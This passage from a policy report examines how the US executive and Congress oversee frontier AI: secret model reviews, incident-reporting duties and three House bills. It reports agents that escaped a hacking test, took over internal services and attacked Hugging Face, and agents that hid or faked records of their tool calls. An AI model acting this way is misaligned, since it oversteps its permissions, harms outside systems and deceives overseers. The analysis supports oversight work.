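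The review counts as consultation if a company hands over its model early enough and would delay the launch in response to an objection. It is less clear whether the review is voluntary, since a company can refuse to change its model but knows what happened to Anthropic. The senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative.

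### Secret tests and public rules

The government has good reasons to classify the tests themselves. A laboratory that knew the questions could train its model to refuse those particular requests, and the model would pass without being much safer. A foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most and which they have not thought of. The tests may also contain working methods of attack. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should be classified and that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release.

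The administration has already described the rules around the tests to the companies whose models it will review, which have the most to gain from gaming the rules. Fear of gaming therefore can't explain why it withholds them from researchers, smaller laboratories and the public. It could still want to hide the rules from foreign governments, but it would be relying on several competing companies and their lawyers to keep them secret.

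De Mooy compares the review with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government published the thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies knew which products needed a licence, but it kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, such as automated hacking. She also wants them to publish how long a review can last, how they choose the trusted partners and how a company can appeal. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

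A published threshold lets a developer stop just below it. De Mooy recognises this problem for thresholds based on computing power, and wants officials to treat any number only as a first screen that they can revise as the technology changes. Most of her other proposals don't have this drawback. For example, an attacker gains nothing by knowing that a review lasts at most 30 days or who hears appeals.

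De Mooy's proposal to let the developer release its model by default when time runs out is riskier. A government that finds something alarming on day 29 would need another way to stop the release. She would require it to name a legal power and give its reasons. But the June suspension showed how uncertain those powers are, so officials might prefer an extension, even an informal one, to a public fight about their authority. Congress could settle this by giving officials a clear power to delay a release for a limited time.

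De Mooy also wants prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction, and annual figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided. Rivals would learn from a notice that a model is unusually capable, which could be a real loss if they had not already guessed it. However, customers can all see when a model they already use is restricted. Foreign governments could also see in June that Fable 5 was gone, so withholding the explanation mainly kept people from judging whether the US government had acted sensibly.

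Critics who disagree about regulation made similar complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said in a post quoted by Nolan that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in private. They would probably disagree about what the rules should say, but both need to see the rules to debate them.

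### The senators' letter of 3 August

Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly addressed their letter to the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, and to three White House officials. They asked nine questions, which cover most of the same ground as De Mooy's criticisms. Among other things, they wanted to know:

- what standard the administration uses to decide that a model is too dangerous;
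- which officials make the decision, and under which laws;
- whether outside experts can take part in the testing;
- what notice a company gets, and how it can present evidence or appeal;
- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk;
- how officials record the changes they ask companies to make.

The question about jailbreaks matters most for future incidents. Researchers regularly find ways past the safeguards of every large model. If one narrow jailbreak justifies a worldwide shutdown, almost any model could be shut down, and a laboratory would have a strong reason not to tell the government about jailbreaks it found itself. A published standard would make laboratories less reluctant to report, because they could tell in advance which reports were likely to lead to a shutdown.

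Mark Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). He may have signed the letter after being briefed on the classified reason, because he still wanted one that he could discuss in public. In the letter, he and his colleagues asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days of receipt, with a classified annex if necessary.

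The White House announced its private framework the day after the senators wrote. It is unclear whether they ever got a reply. Answering most of their questions would have required the administration to publish much of what it had just decided to withhold.

### A duty to report, without a law or a penalty

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the Super Intelligence Force took a much firmer line. In a statement on 9 October, it said that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was a critical national security responsibility and not optional. It demanded that Anthropic be immediately and fully transparent with the affected parties and the public, and cooperate with federal and state police. It also said that delayed notification, inadequate repairs and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

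The statement specified no penalties, as RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it was unclear how the government would check compliance. The Force has no statutory authority, so it could not have created a legal duty by itself. At its first official meeting six days later, it discussed no new laws or rules.

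Clayton seemed to acknowledge this on 17 October. He said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering making reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk (2026). He also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the Force had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems.

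The demand probably has some effect even without penalties, because laboratories want good relations with officials who can delay their next model. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents within a week of the statement, but it had already promised in September to report such events, so it might have disclosed them anyway.

Informal pressure works best on companies that deal with the White House regularly. A small company running agents on someone else's model, as Trajectory Labs did, has less to lose and may never have heard of the Force. The demand also did not define "incident", so a company that wanted to comply would have had to guess whether a blocked attempt or a strange message counted.

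### What the October practices say about telling others

A week later, on 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices that included a definition. Three of the practices concern communication, and The National Law Review summarises what a company should do under them after a control incident.

The company should first notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. In the attack on Hugging Face, this would have included the Modal customer whose software the agents launched the attack from, and the person whose account they filled with stolen credentials. The company should also give the affected parties' security teams the relevant timelines and transcripts. Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules require this much.

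The company should then make its legally required reports to CISA and the police. After that, the agencies encourage it to tell CAISSI and the NSA's centre about control incidents and near-misses. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just which computer it entered. This is sensible because a report of only "unauthorised access to one server" would look the same whether a criminal or a confused agent was responsible.

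The practices are weakest on informing the public. They call for disclosure when and where it is required, which adds little in the many cases where no law requires it. But the recommended steps do include an independent forensic audit, preserving model weights, logs and the agents' written reasoning, having people verify the key facts, and cross-checking those facts with models from outside the family that caused the incident. If a company follows this advice, an investigator could later check its account, even if the public had heard nothing at the time.

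The state laws required no report in the hypothetical data theft, but a developer following the practices would tell the outside company, anyone whose account the agent used, CAISSI and the NSA. The practices are voluntary, however, so the developers that most want to keep an incident quiet are the least likely to follow them.

The National Law Review expects courts, insurers and business partners to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable behaviour, which may make them harder to ignore over time. It also advises companies to investigate through lawyers where appropriate, as OpenAI did, because this can bring legal protection. This can conflict with the advice to share timelines and transcripts, since a company may lose that protection if it gives the material to a victim who could sue. The agencies' document does not address this problem.

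### Relief from liability

In November the Force instead tried to encourage more companies to report incidents by asking federal agencies to limit the companies' legal liability. The accounts differ on which companies would benefit.

Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force encouraged regulators not to punish companies whose defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed. In this account, the liability relief is for victims of attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, says the relief is for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents and would last at least 12 months. Emergent dates the guidance to 14 November, a Saturday, but also says that officials met on a Thursday, so the meeting was probably on 12 November.

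Geller's version is more likely. He quotes the Force describing organisations that had "reasonable protections in place" until recently, which fits a hospital or a bank much better than a laboratory whose agent has escaped. The 12-month figure comes from Emergent's account, which attributes the announcement to an administration official. Both versions could be partly true if the Force wanted both victims and developers to share more information.

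If the relief is only for victims, it could still help bring incidents to light. More victims might come forward, as Hugging Face did, if they did not fear a fine for having been hacked, and a laboratory could then compare their reports with its own records. But a company with careless security could blame AI for a break-in that any competent attacker could have managed, so regulators would need to check what defences the company had.

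Relief for victims would do almost nothing to make laboratories more candid about their own agents. Neither version would fully protect a laboratory, because the Force can only urge federal agencies to hold back and can't stop a victim from suing or a state attorney general from seeking penalties under state law.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI is the federal body best placed to tell the public that a laboratory's account of an incident, or the White House's, is wrong. It tests models itself and belongs to the Commerce Department rather than an intelligence agency. But its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

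In November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees the arrangement as part of a wider move to treat model safety as a national security matter that the executive decides in secret. He thinks this neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His organisation had argued in June that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight (Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity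 Policy* (2026)).

Others think the centre would gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. This is plausible because an underfunded office can discover that a model is dangerous and still fail to get anyone's attention. If its staff can call the White House directly, a warning may reach someone who can act on it within hours.

Warnings could reach the White House sooner and the public later or not at all. The best evidence so far is the centre's publishing record, which supports the critics. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments only days after the June order. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. An informal reporting line also leaves fewer records than a formal one, so it would be hard to find out later whether anyone had asked for a finding to be softened.

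None of this proves that the White House has interfered with a test result. The centre may have stopped publishing because the new review made its work classified, or because it had too few staff. The administration could easily give either explanation in public. It could also remove much of the suspicion by letting the centre publish a short summary of each assessment without the dangerous details.

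Under the new arrangement, a company that voluntarily tells CAISSI about an embarrassing near-miss might reasonably expect the White House to know the same day. Some companies will share less as a result, while others may prefer the arrangement because it would get them the attention of people who can help or restrict them.

### The meetings and warnings of early December

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed for appointing auditors and setting up internal controls, but none for incident reporting, which the Force had called compulsory eight weeks earlier. According to Emergent, Michael had told the November meeting that he was still working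 with the companies on standard reporting procedures. A laboratory that discovered an incident that week would still have had to decide whom in Washington to call first.

In the same week, the government responded more openly to discoveries by several laboratories that could weaken the encryption protecting bank accounts, medical records and state secrets. On 30 November Anthropic said it had found a method that quantum computers, which are still under development, could use even against encryption designed to resist them. On 2 December the NSA publicly advised agencies that handle national security systems to upgrade their encryption and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

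The NSA called the discoveries, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The NSA, CISA and the cyber director's office said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, since adversaries can collect encrypted data now and read it years later, but a bank manager who saw only one of them might have panicked or done nothing. Outsiders don't know when the laboratories first told the government, so they can't tell whether officials had days or months to prepare this advice.

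## When Congress is informed and when it is consulted

No federal law required anyone to tell Congress that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Members could read the company's public announcement on 21 July. For other kinds of sudden and secret news, Congress has spent about fifty years writing rules on what the executive must tell it and when. Three AI bills introduced in 2026 resemble those rules in several ways and share some of their weaknesses.

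### Rules for spying, war and hacked agencies

The broadest rule, section 3091 of title 50 of the US Code, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. Under the same section, an activity can start without the committees' approval.

Section 3093 of the U.S. Code sets further rules for covert actions, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The president must approve each one in a document called a finding and report it in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation begins. If he decides that extraordinary circumstances make it essential to limit access, he can tell only the Gang of Eight: the party leaders of both houses, plus the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.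 Congress created this option in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

The president has to give reasons for limiting the notice. Since 2010 he has also had to give the other committee members a general description of the finding. Within 180 days he must show them the finding or explain again why he can't. These conditions make the secret shallower, in Pozen's terms, because the excluded members know the finding exists and can ask about it.

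A president who gives no prior notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The law doesn't define "timely." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), the committees must also be told if a covert action changes significantly or fails.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 goes further and requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before he sends armed forces into hostilities. The House committee behind it explained that consulting means asking members for advice while a decision is pending, and that merely informing them is not enough. The president must then report in writing within 48 hours. He has to withdraw the forces after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress authorises them to stay.

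A 2014 law requires federal agencies to tell several congressional committees about a major computer security incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred. Congress can hear more than a week after a break-in is discovered, because the agency first has to decide that the incident is major. The Treasury learned on 8 December 2024 that a hacker had broken in through a supplier's software, and wrote to the Senate Banking Committee on 30 December.

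| Rule | Who hears | When | Rung on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities | Both intelligence committees | "Currently", and beforehand if a planned activity is significant | Informed, sometimes beforehand |
| Covert action, normal notice | Both intelligence committees | After approval, before it starts | Informed beforehand |
| Covert action, limited notice | Gang of Eight | After approval, before it starts | Informed beforehand |
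| Covert action, no prior notice | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" | Informed afterwards |
| Hostilities, before they start | Congress | "In every possible instance" | Consulted |
| Hostilities, first 48 hours | The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore | Within 48 hours | Informed afterwards |
| Hostilities, after 60 to 90 days | Congress | Before the forces can stay longer | Consent required |
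| Major cyber incident at an agency | Several committees | Within seven days | Informed afterwards |

Telling only the Gang of Eight, instead of two committees with about 40 members, is mainly a way to prevent leaks. It saves very little time, although eight people are easier to gather for a discussion. A president who is short of time can use the vaguer exceptions, since he decides what is "timely" and what is "possible".

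### Cuba, Iran and the surveillance programme

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and a small group of advisers spent most of a week debating whether to bomb, invade or blockade the island. Congress had adjourned, so the Air Force flew some congressional leaders back to Washington. Kennedy told them about the blockade late in the afternoon of 22 October and announced it on television at seven that evening.

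Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright objected that a blockade was too weak and argued for an invasion. Kennedy listened but had already made his decision, so he informed them rather than consulted them. This was probably fortunate, because historians now know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invading army.

This is a weaker argument against consulting legislators in a crisis than it looks, because the senators had only about an hour. Many of Kennedy's own advisers had also favoured an attack on the first day, and some changed their minds as they talked. The senators might have done the same if they had joined the debate on the third or fourth day, but more people would then have known a secret that Kennedy badly wanted to keep from Moscow until he was ready to act.

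Congress learned of the Iran-Contra affair only after the event. On 17 January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding that authorised arms sales to Iran, which he hoped would help free American hostages in Lebanon. He directed the head of the CIA not to report the finding to Congress until told otherwise. Legislators learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them. They then found out that officials had used some of the profits to fund the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua, despite a ban on such aid.

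Publicity might have endangered the hostages, so the secrecy was defensible at first. But Reagan set no date to review it, and it lasted nine and a half months. The law already required the president to notify Congress in a "timely fashion". In December 1986 the Justice Department argued that this wording gave him almost unlimited discretion over when to do so. Congress rewrote the law in 1991 but kept the phrase. Its negotiators said they understood it to mean within a few days, while President George H. W. Bush said he might wait longer if the Constitution allowed it.

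The administration of President George W. Bush briefed only a few members of Congress on its warrantless surveillance programme. One was Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. On 17 July 2003 he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not free to consult his staff or counsel. He therefore felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He put a copy in a safe, and the public learned of the letter only after *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005.

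The limited briefings may also have broken the law. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2006 that the exception for covert actions did not seem to apply, because the programme collected intelligence and didn't try to influence events abroad. The full committees should probably have been told about the programme.

In March 2004, when the Justice Department refused to certify part of the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme as legal, the White House called in eight congressional leaders. This was close to real consultation, since the president had a decision to make that week. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue. Several of them denied it. The public couldn't check who was right, because the meeting was secret.

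### What a briefed member can do

Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired Rockefeller's committee, criticized him in 2005, saying that senators have many ways to influence the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools".

Roberts had a point, because a member can object to the president in person, ask for another briefing or try to cut off funding. Cutting off funding has been the most effective of these. After the intelligence committees learned about the CIA's support for the Contras, the House voted 411 to 0 in December 1982 to ban the use of funds for overthrowing Nicaragua's government. A member can also reveal a secret in a speech in Congress without risk of prosecution, although colleagues may punish the member. The Senate has a formal procedure for voting to publish classified information against the president's wishes.

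Members of Congress need their colleagues' support to cut off money or to publish a secret by vote, and a member who isn't allowed to tell anyone can't organise a vote. A member can give a speech alone, but that reveals the secret to everyone, including foreign enemies. Rockefeller couldn't even ask a lawyer whether the programme was legal. Briefing members under these restrictions gave the administration some political cover but left the members with very little influence.

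Congress can usually act more easily on news of an AI incident because most of it isn't classified. A committee chair who hears that an agent has escaped from a test can ask an engineer what that means, call the company or hold a hearing. She would lose much of this freedom if an agency classified the report, or if the company told her only on condition that she keep it to herself.

### Leaks and the president's authority

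The executive usually justifies limiting notice by saying that Congress leaks. The Republican minority on the Iran-Contra committees, led by then-Congressman Dick Cheney, made this argument in 1987 and proposed shrinking the Gang of Eight to four members.

Telling Congress does add some risk of a leak, because every extra person does. At the invented leak rate of 0.5% per person used earlier, adding ten members of Congress to a group of 40 raises the chance of a leak from 18% to 22%. But almost any government secret is known to many more people in the executive branch than in Congress, so Congress can't be the main danger. Reagan's silence toward Congress didn't prevent a leak either, since the news came out in Beirut.

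The case for delaying notice to Congress is stronger when lives depend on keeping a secret for a very short time. In January 1980 the CIA and Canada smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran disguised as a film crew. President Carter didn't tell the intelligence committees in advance. The diplomats were safe within days, which ended this reason for secrecy.

Presidents also say that the Constitution makes them commander in chief and gives them control of diplomacy, so Congress can't always force them to share such secrets. Defenders of Congress reply that it can't fund or regulate things it doesn't know about. The courts have never settled the question. The president's claim is much weaker for an incident at a private laboratory, because Congress has broad power to regulate business, and a report from OpenAI to the Commerce Department isn't a military order or a negotiation with another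 country.

### Why a laboratory's incident falls outside the rules

Each of the older rules applies to something the government does or owns. An AI company testing its own model isn't carrying out an intelligence activity or a covert action, or sending armed forces into hostilities. The seven-day rule covers federal information systems, including those contractors run for an agency, but not Hugging Face's servers.

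An incident can still come under these rules indirectly. If an AI agent steals personal records from a federal agency, the agency may have to report the theft to Congress as a major incident. The visa applications probably didn't qualify, since the State Department processed none of them and said its systems were intact. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and the CIA tried to find out how, the intelligence committees would have a right to hear about the CIA's work. They might learn of the theft that way, even though nobody had to report the theft itself.

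The rules apply more directly when the government runs the model. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos by April 2026. If a Mythos agent at the NSA escaped and damaged an intelligence network, that would probably be a significant intelligence failure, which agencies must report to the congressional intelligence committees. Anthropic would not have to report the same escape from its own systems to Congress.

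Even a committee that receives such a report may not be able to judge it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, calls this problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. National security agencies already hide their decisions from most outsiders, and with machine learning, even the people who built or use a system often can't explain why it produced a particular result.

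Suppose an agency tells the intelligence committees that a model helps choose whose communications to examine. A member can ask how often the model is wrong, but if analysts never check the people it rejects, even a candid agency couldn't answer. The committee would need test results and someone who can interpret them, and Rockefeller wasn't allowed to seek that sort of help.

In a 2023 Lawfare article, Deeks considered whether Congress could regulate the riskiest uses of AI in national security as it regulates covert action. Senior officials would have to approve each use, and the committees would receive notice. This would suit planned uses well, because somebody has to decide to start them and could take responsibility in writing. It would do less for sudden failures such as an agent's escape. No official approves these in advance, so Congress would hear about them only under a separate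 duty to report incidents.

### Three bills in the House

Three bills introduced in the House in the summer of 2026 would create such a duty for private companies, but they differ considerably in whom the companies would have to tell.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports to | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, and the police in emergencies | Department of Homeland Security |
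| Developer's deadline | 7 days, less if serious harm is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days |
| Congress hears of an incident | Ten leaders and chairs, within 48 hours for the gravest reports and 30 days for some others | In a yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 | Only if the department issues an order |
| Congress hears of an emergency order | The bill creates no such orders | Four committees, within 3 days | Congress, with no stated deadline |
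| Consulted before an order | – | An under secretary of commerce, and usually the developer | The Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence |

None of the bills requires anyone to consult Congress, or to tell the company whose server an agent has entered.

### A timeline under the AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has the broadest list of reportable events. It includes attempts by a model to deceive its operators or get unauthorised access to systems, even if nobody is hurt. It also covers credible attempts to steal weights, and dangerous capabilities in hacking, weapons or AI research. Developers would also have to report near-misses in which luck or an outsider, rather than their own safeguards, prevented the harm.

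The bill has a better exception for tests than the state laws do. A developer could leave bad behaviour unreported only if a test designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model wasn't in production use, and the behaviour didn't suggest that the model would act similarly once deployed. OpenAI's agents built their message board during a hacking test, but it is hard to argue that the test was designed to elicit that behaviour.

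If the bill had been in force by May 2026 and had covered OpenAI's models, the Commerce Department and Congress would have heard by the dates in the table at the latest. The dates depend on which discovery OpenAI treated as reportable. The table assumes that the first sighting was on 31 May.

| What OpenAI's staff discovered | Report to Commerce due | Congress told, if the risk is imminent or ongoing | Congress told otherwise |
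|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May: agents use a message board and reach the internet | 7 June | 9 June | 7 July |
| 27 June: agents scan the research network | 4 July | 6 July | 3 August |
| 5 July: agents have taken over the Artifactory service | 12 July | 14 July | 11 August |
| 20 July: agents probably attacked Hugging Face | 27 July | 29 July | 26 August |

The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. If OpenAI had reported the first sighting, Congress would have known before the attack even under the slower deadline. But the staff who saw the message board did not treat it as an emergency, and the leaders responsible for detection had not heard of it. A report on the Artifactory takeover would have been due a day after the attack began.

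In the last row, Congress could have waited until 29 July for news that OpenAI gave the public on 21 July. The bill requires faster reports when serious harm is imminent or continuing, so the Commerce Department might have shortened this wait. The department would have had to set the faster deadline by regulation.

The last column also depends on a generous reading of the bill. The 30-day deadline applies to reports "submitted under paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill means supplementary reports with new information. On a literal reading, the Commerce Department would never have to tell Congress about an ordinary first report that needed no supplement. This may be a drafting mistake, since another paragraph (2) in the bill lists all the reportable activities.

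### Which members would hear

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would inform the four party leaders and six committee chairs. Six of these ten people also belong to the Gang of Eight. The bill leaves out the Gang's other two members, who are the senior minority members of the intelligence committees, and includes no minority members from the other four committees. The Gang of Eight has four members from each party, but when one party controls both houses, the bill's list has eight from that party and two from the other.

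The list's partisan imbalance is a serious flaw in a rule about secrets. In 2026, eight Republicans and only two Democrats, who had less reason to protect a Republican administration, would have received news that might embarrass it. From January 2027 the numbers will be reversed. Only two Republicans, who have less reason to attack the administration, would be told, and the administration will fear that the eight Democrats might leak its mistakes. Adding the senior minority member of each committee would bring the list to 16, with eight from each party. At the invented leak rate, the six extra people would add about two percentage points to the chance of a leak from a group of 50.

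The bill requires the department to "inform" the ten but doesn't specify whether they may consult their staff. The Commerce Secretary would write the rules for protecting sensitive information, so he could decide whether a committee chair may show a report to an engineer. If the rules forbade it, the chair, like Rockefeller, would have to assess the information without expert help.

Developers would get strong protection in return. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments couldn't use the information in it to regulate or punish that developer. Governments could still use the information to reduce a danger, and a victim could still sue with facts obtained elsewhere. This should make reports more candid, but it might make it harder for a regulator to act on an obvious pattern of carelessness if the developer reported it first.

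### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's, but it does not require that anyone be hurt when a developer loses control of a model or a thief gains access to its weights. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have been reportable as a loss of control. If the reporting period began on 20 July, the report would have been due by 23 July.

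From January 2028, Congress would receive only a yearly summary of incidents from the under secretary in charge, with the names removed. State attorneys general could ask to receive the individual incident reports. Ohio's attorney general could then read about an incident at OpenAI within days, while the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee might wait months for an anonymous version.

The bill has different rules for emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He would normally have to warn the developer first and let it respond or fix the problem. If there was no time for that, he would have to say so in writing. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 days unless he renewed it based on new findings.

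The commerce and judiciary committees of both houses would receive a copy of any order, with the reasons for it, within three days. The reasons would have to be unclassified as far as possible, with a secret annex if needed. The Secretary would also publish final orders and would have to justify any redactions. He wouldn't have to publish provisional orders, so customers could still lose access to a model for up to 45 days without an official explanation.

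If the bill had been law in June and the Commerce Secretary had used it against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the committees would have had his reasons by 15 June. Instead, five senators were still asking for them on 3 August. To stop officials from avoiding the procedure, the bill would make it the only way for any part of the executive, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

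Officials could still avoid the bill's requirements by giving a different reason for acting. A "narrow jailbreak" may not amount to an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary could say instead that he was protecting national security under export law. The bill would then require nothing from him. He might even understate a danger to reduce paperwork and avoid reporting to Congress.

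### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the third bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Moran on 23 July. It would require companies with large AI businesses to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order these companies to slow, restrict or stop a system involved in an incident.

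The bill requires a report to Congress "upon an order" but sets no deadline, so the timing could be disputed, as "timely fashion" was in 1986. If an incident led to no order, Congress wouldn't have to be told. Customers would be better informed than under the FRONTIER Act, because the company would have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them. In June, this would have spared hospitals and banks some confusion when Anthropic's models became unavailable.

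The bill may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, that the attack began in a test, and that OpenAI had not released the model used. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. But the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. One of the two models used was also already on the market. Lieu and Moran could easily remove the doubt by specifying that the exclusion ends when an agent leaves the test environment.

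Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the drafters can't have been reacting to that incident. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a better objection in the same article, that officials very probably couldn't use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion.

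The dates support him, since OpenAI didn't notice for more than a week and the bill would then have given it another 15 days to report. A shutdown order could still have been useful later. OpenAI didn't find and stop the last version of the model until 29 July, nine days after it realised what had happened, and an official with the power to give orders might have made it act faster.

### How Congress heard in 2026

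Laboratories told some legislators about dangerous capabilities, for example in April's classified briefings. No public record shows that anyone gave Congress early private notice of an incident. Individual members may have received calls, but their public statements rely on what companies had already published.

On 15 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked the leaders of both parties for quick legislation. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, they cited disclosures by Anthropic and Meta and a review that METR and Redwood Research conducted at OpenAI's invitation. The reviewers found that OpenAI's agents looked for ways to hide or falsify records of what they did. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, an agent successfully faked a tool call (a record of using some program). The reviewers called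 this small-scale.

Legislators would want to know about the fakes, partly because deception is one of the triggers in the state reporting laws. Members of Congress wrote their letter eight weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, and they had the detail only because OpenAI let outsiders look. They wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern".

A week earlier, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had begun investigating the break-in, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Investigators can obtain information that a company leaves out of its own account. For example, the outside reviewers looked only at 7 to 13 July, so Hawley could ask for the records from May and June to find out who saw the message board and whom they told. He is not known to have published any findings yet.

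The House then recessed a day early, until after the midterm elections, so its members were away from Washington in October when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Congress was also away during the 1962 missile crisis, and Kennedy used Air Force planes to bring its leaders back. A notice requirement should probably name people whom an agency can reach by secure telephone at any time of year, since committees may not meet for weeks.

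Senate Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Thune, the majority leader, said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while" but didn't say when it would be ready.

### A caucus with a rapid-response role

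On 19 November Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When there is a significant incident, the caucus plans to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members and staff and look for policy responses (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the caucus will use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what went wrong.

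Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, including Obernolte. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) calls this notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. With the three chairs, the caucus has 29 members, including the main sponsors of all three bills.

Most members of Congress don't sit on a committee that deals with AI. The caucus could fill this gap by giving their staff a briefing they can discuss openly. But it is a voluntary group with no subpoena power and no budget of its own, so it will learn only what companies choose to tell it. A laboratory that has just had an embarrassing accident may send a vice president with a short statement, or decline to come until its investigation is finished.

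Members would also hear after the event, so the caucus would inform them rather than consult them. The caucus could do more when a company is deciding whether to restart a suspended model, because that decision may take weeks. An engineer who has to explain the new safeguards to legislators from both parties might find that one of the explanations is weak.

### After the Democrats' victory

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January 2027 they will chair the committees and control subpoenas. Their plans include examining how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues.

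Congressional Democrats disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some of the incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

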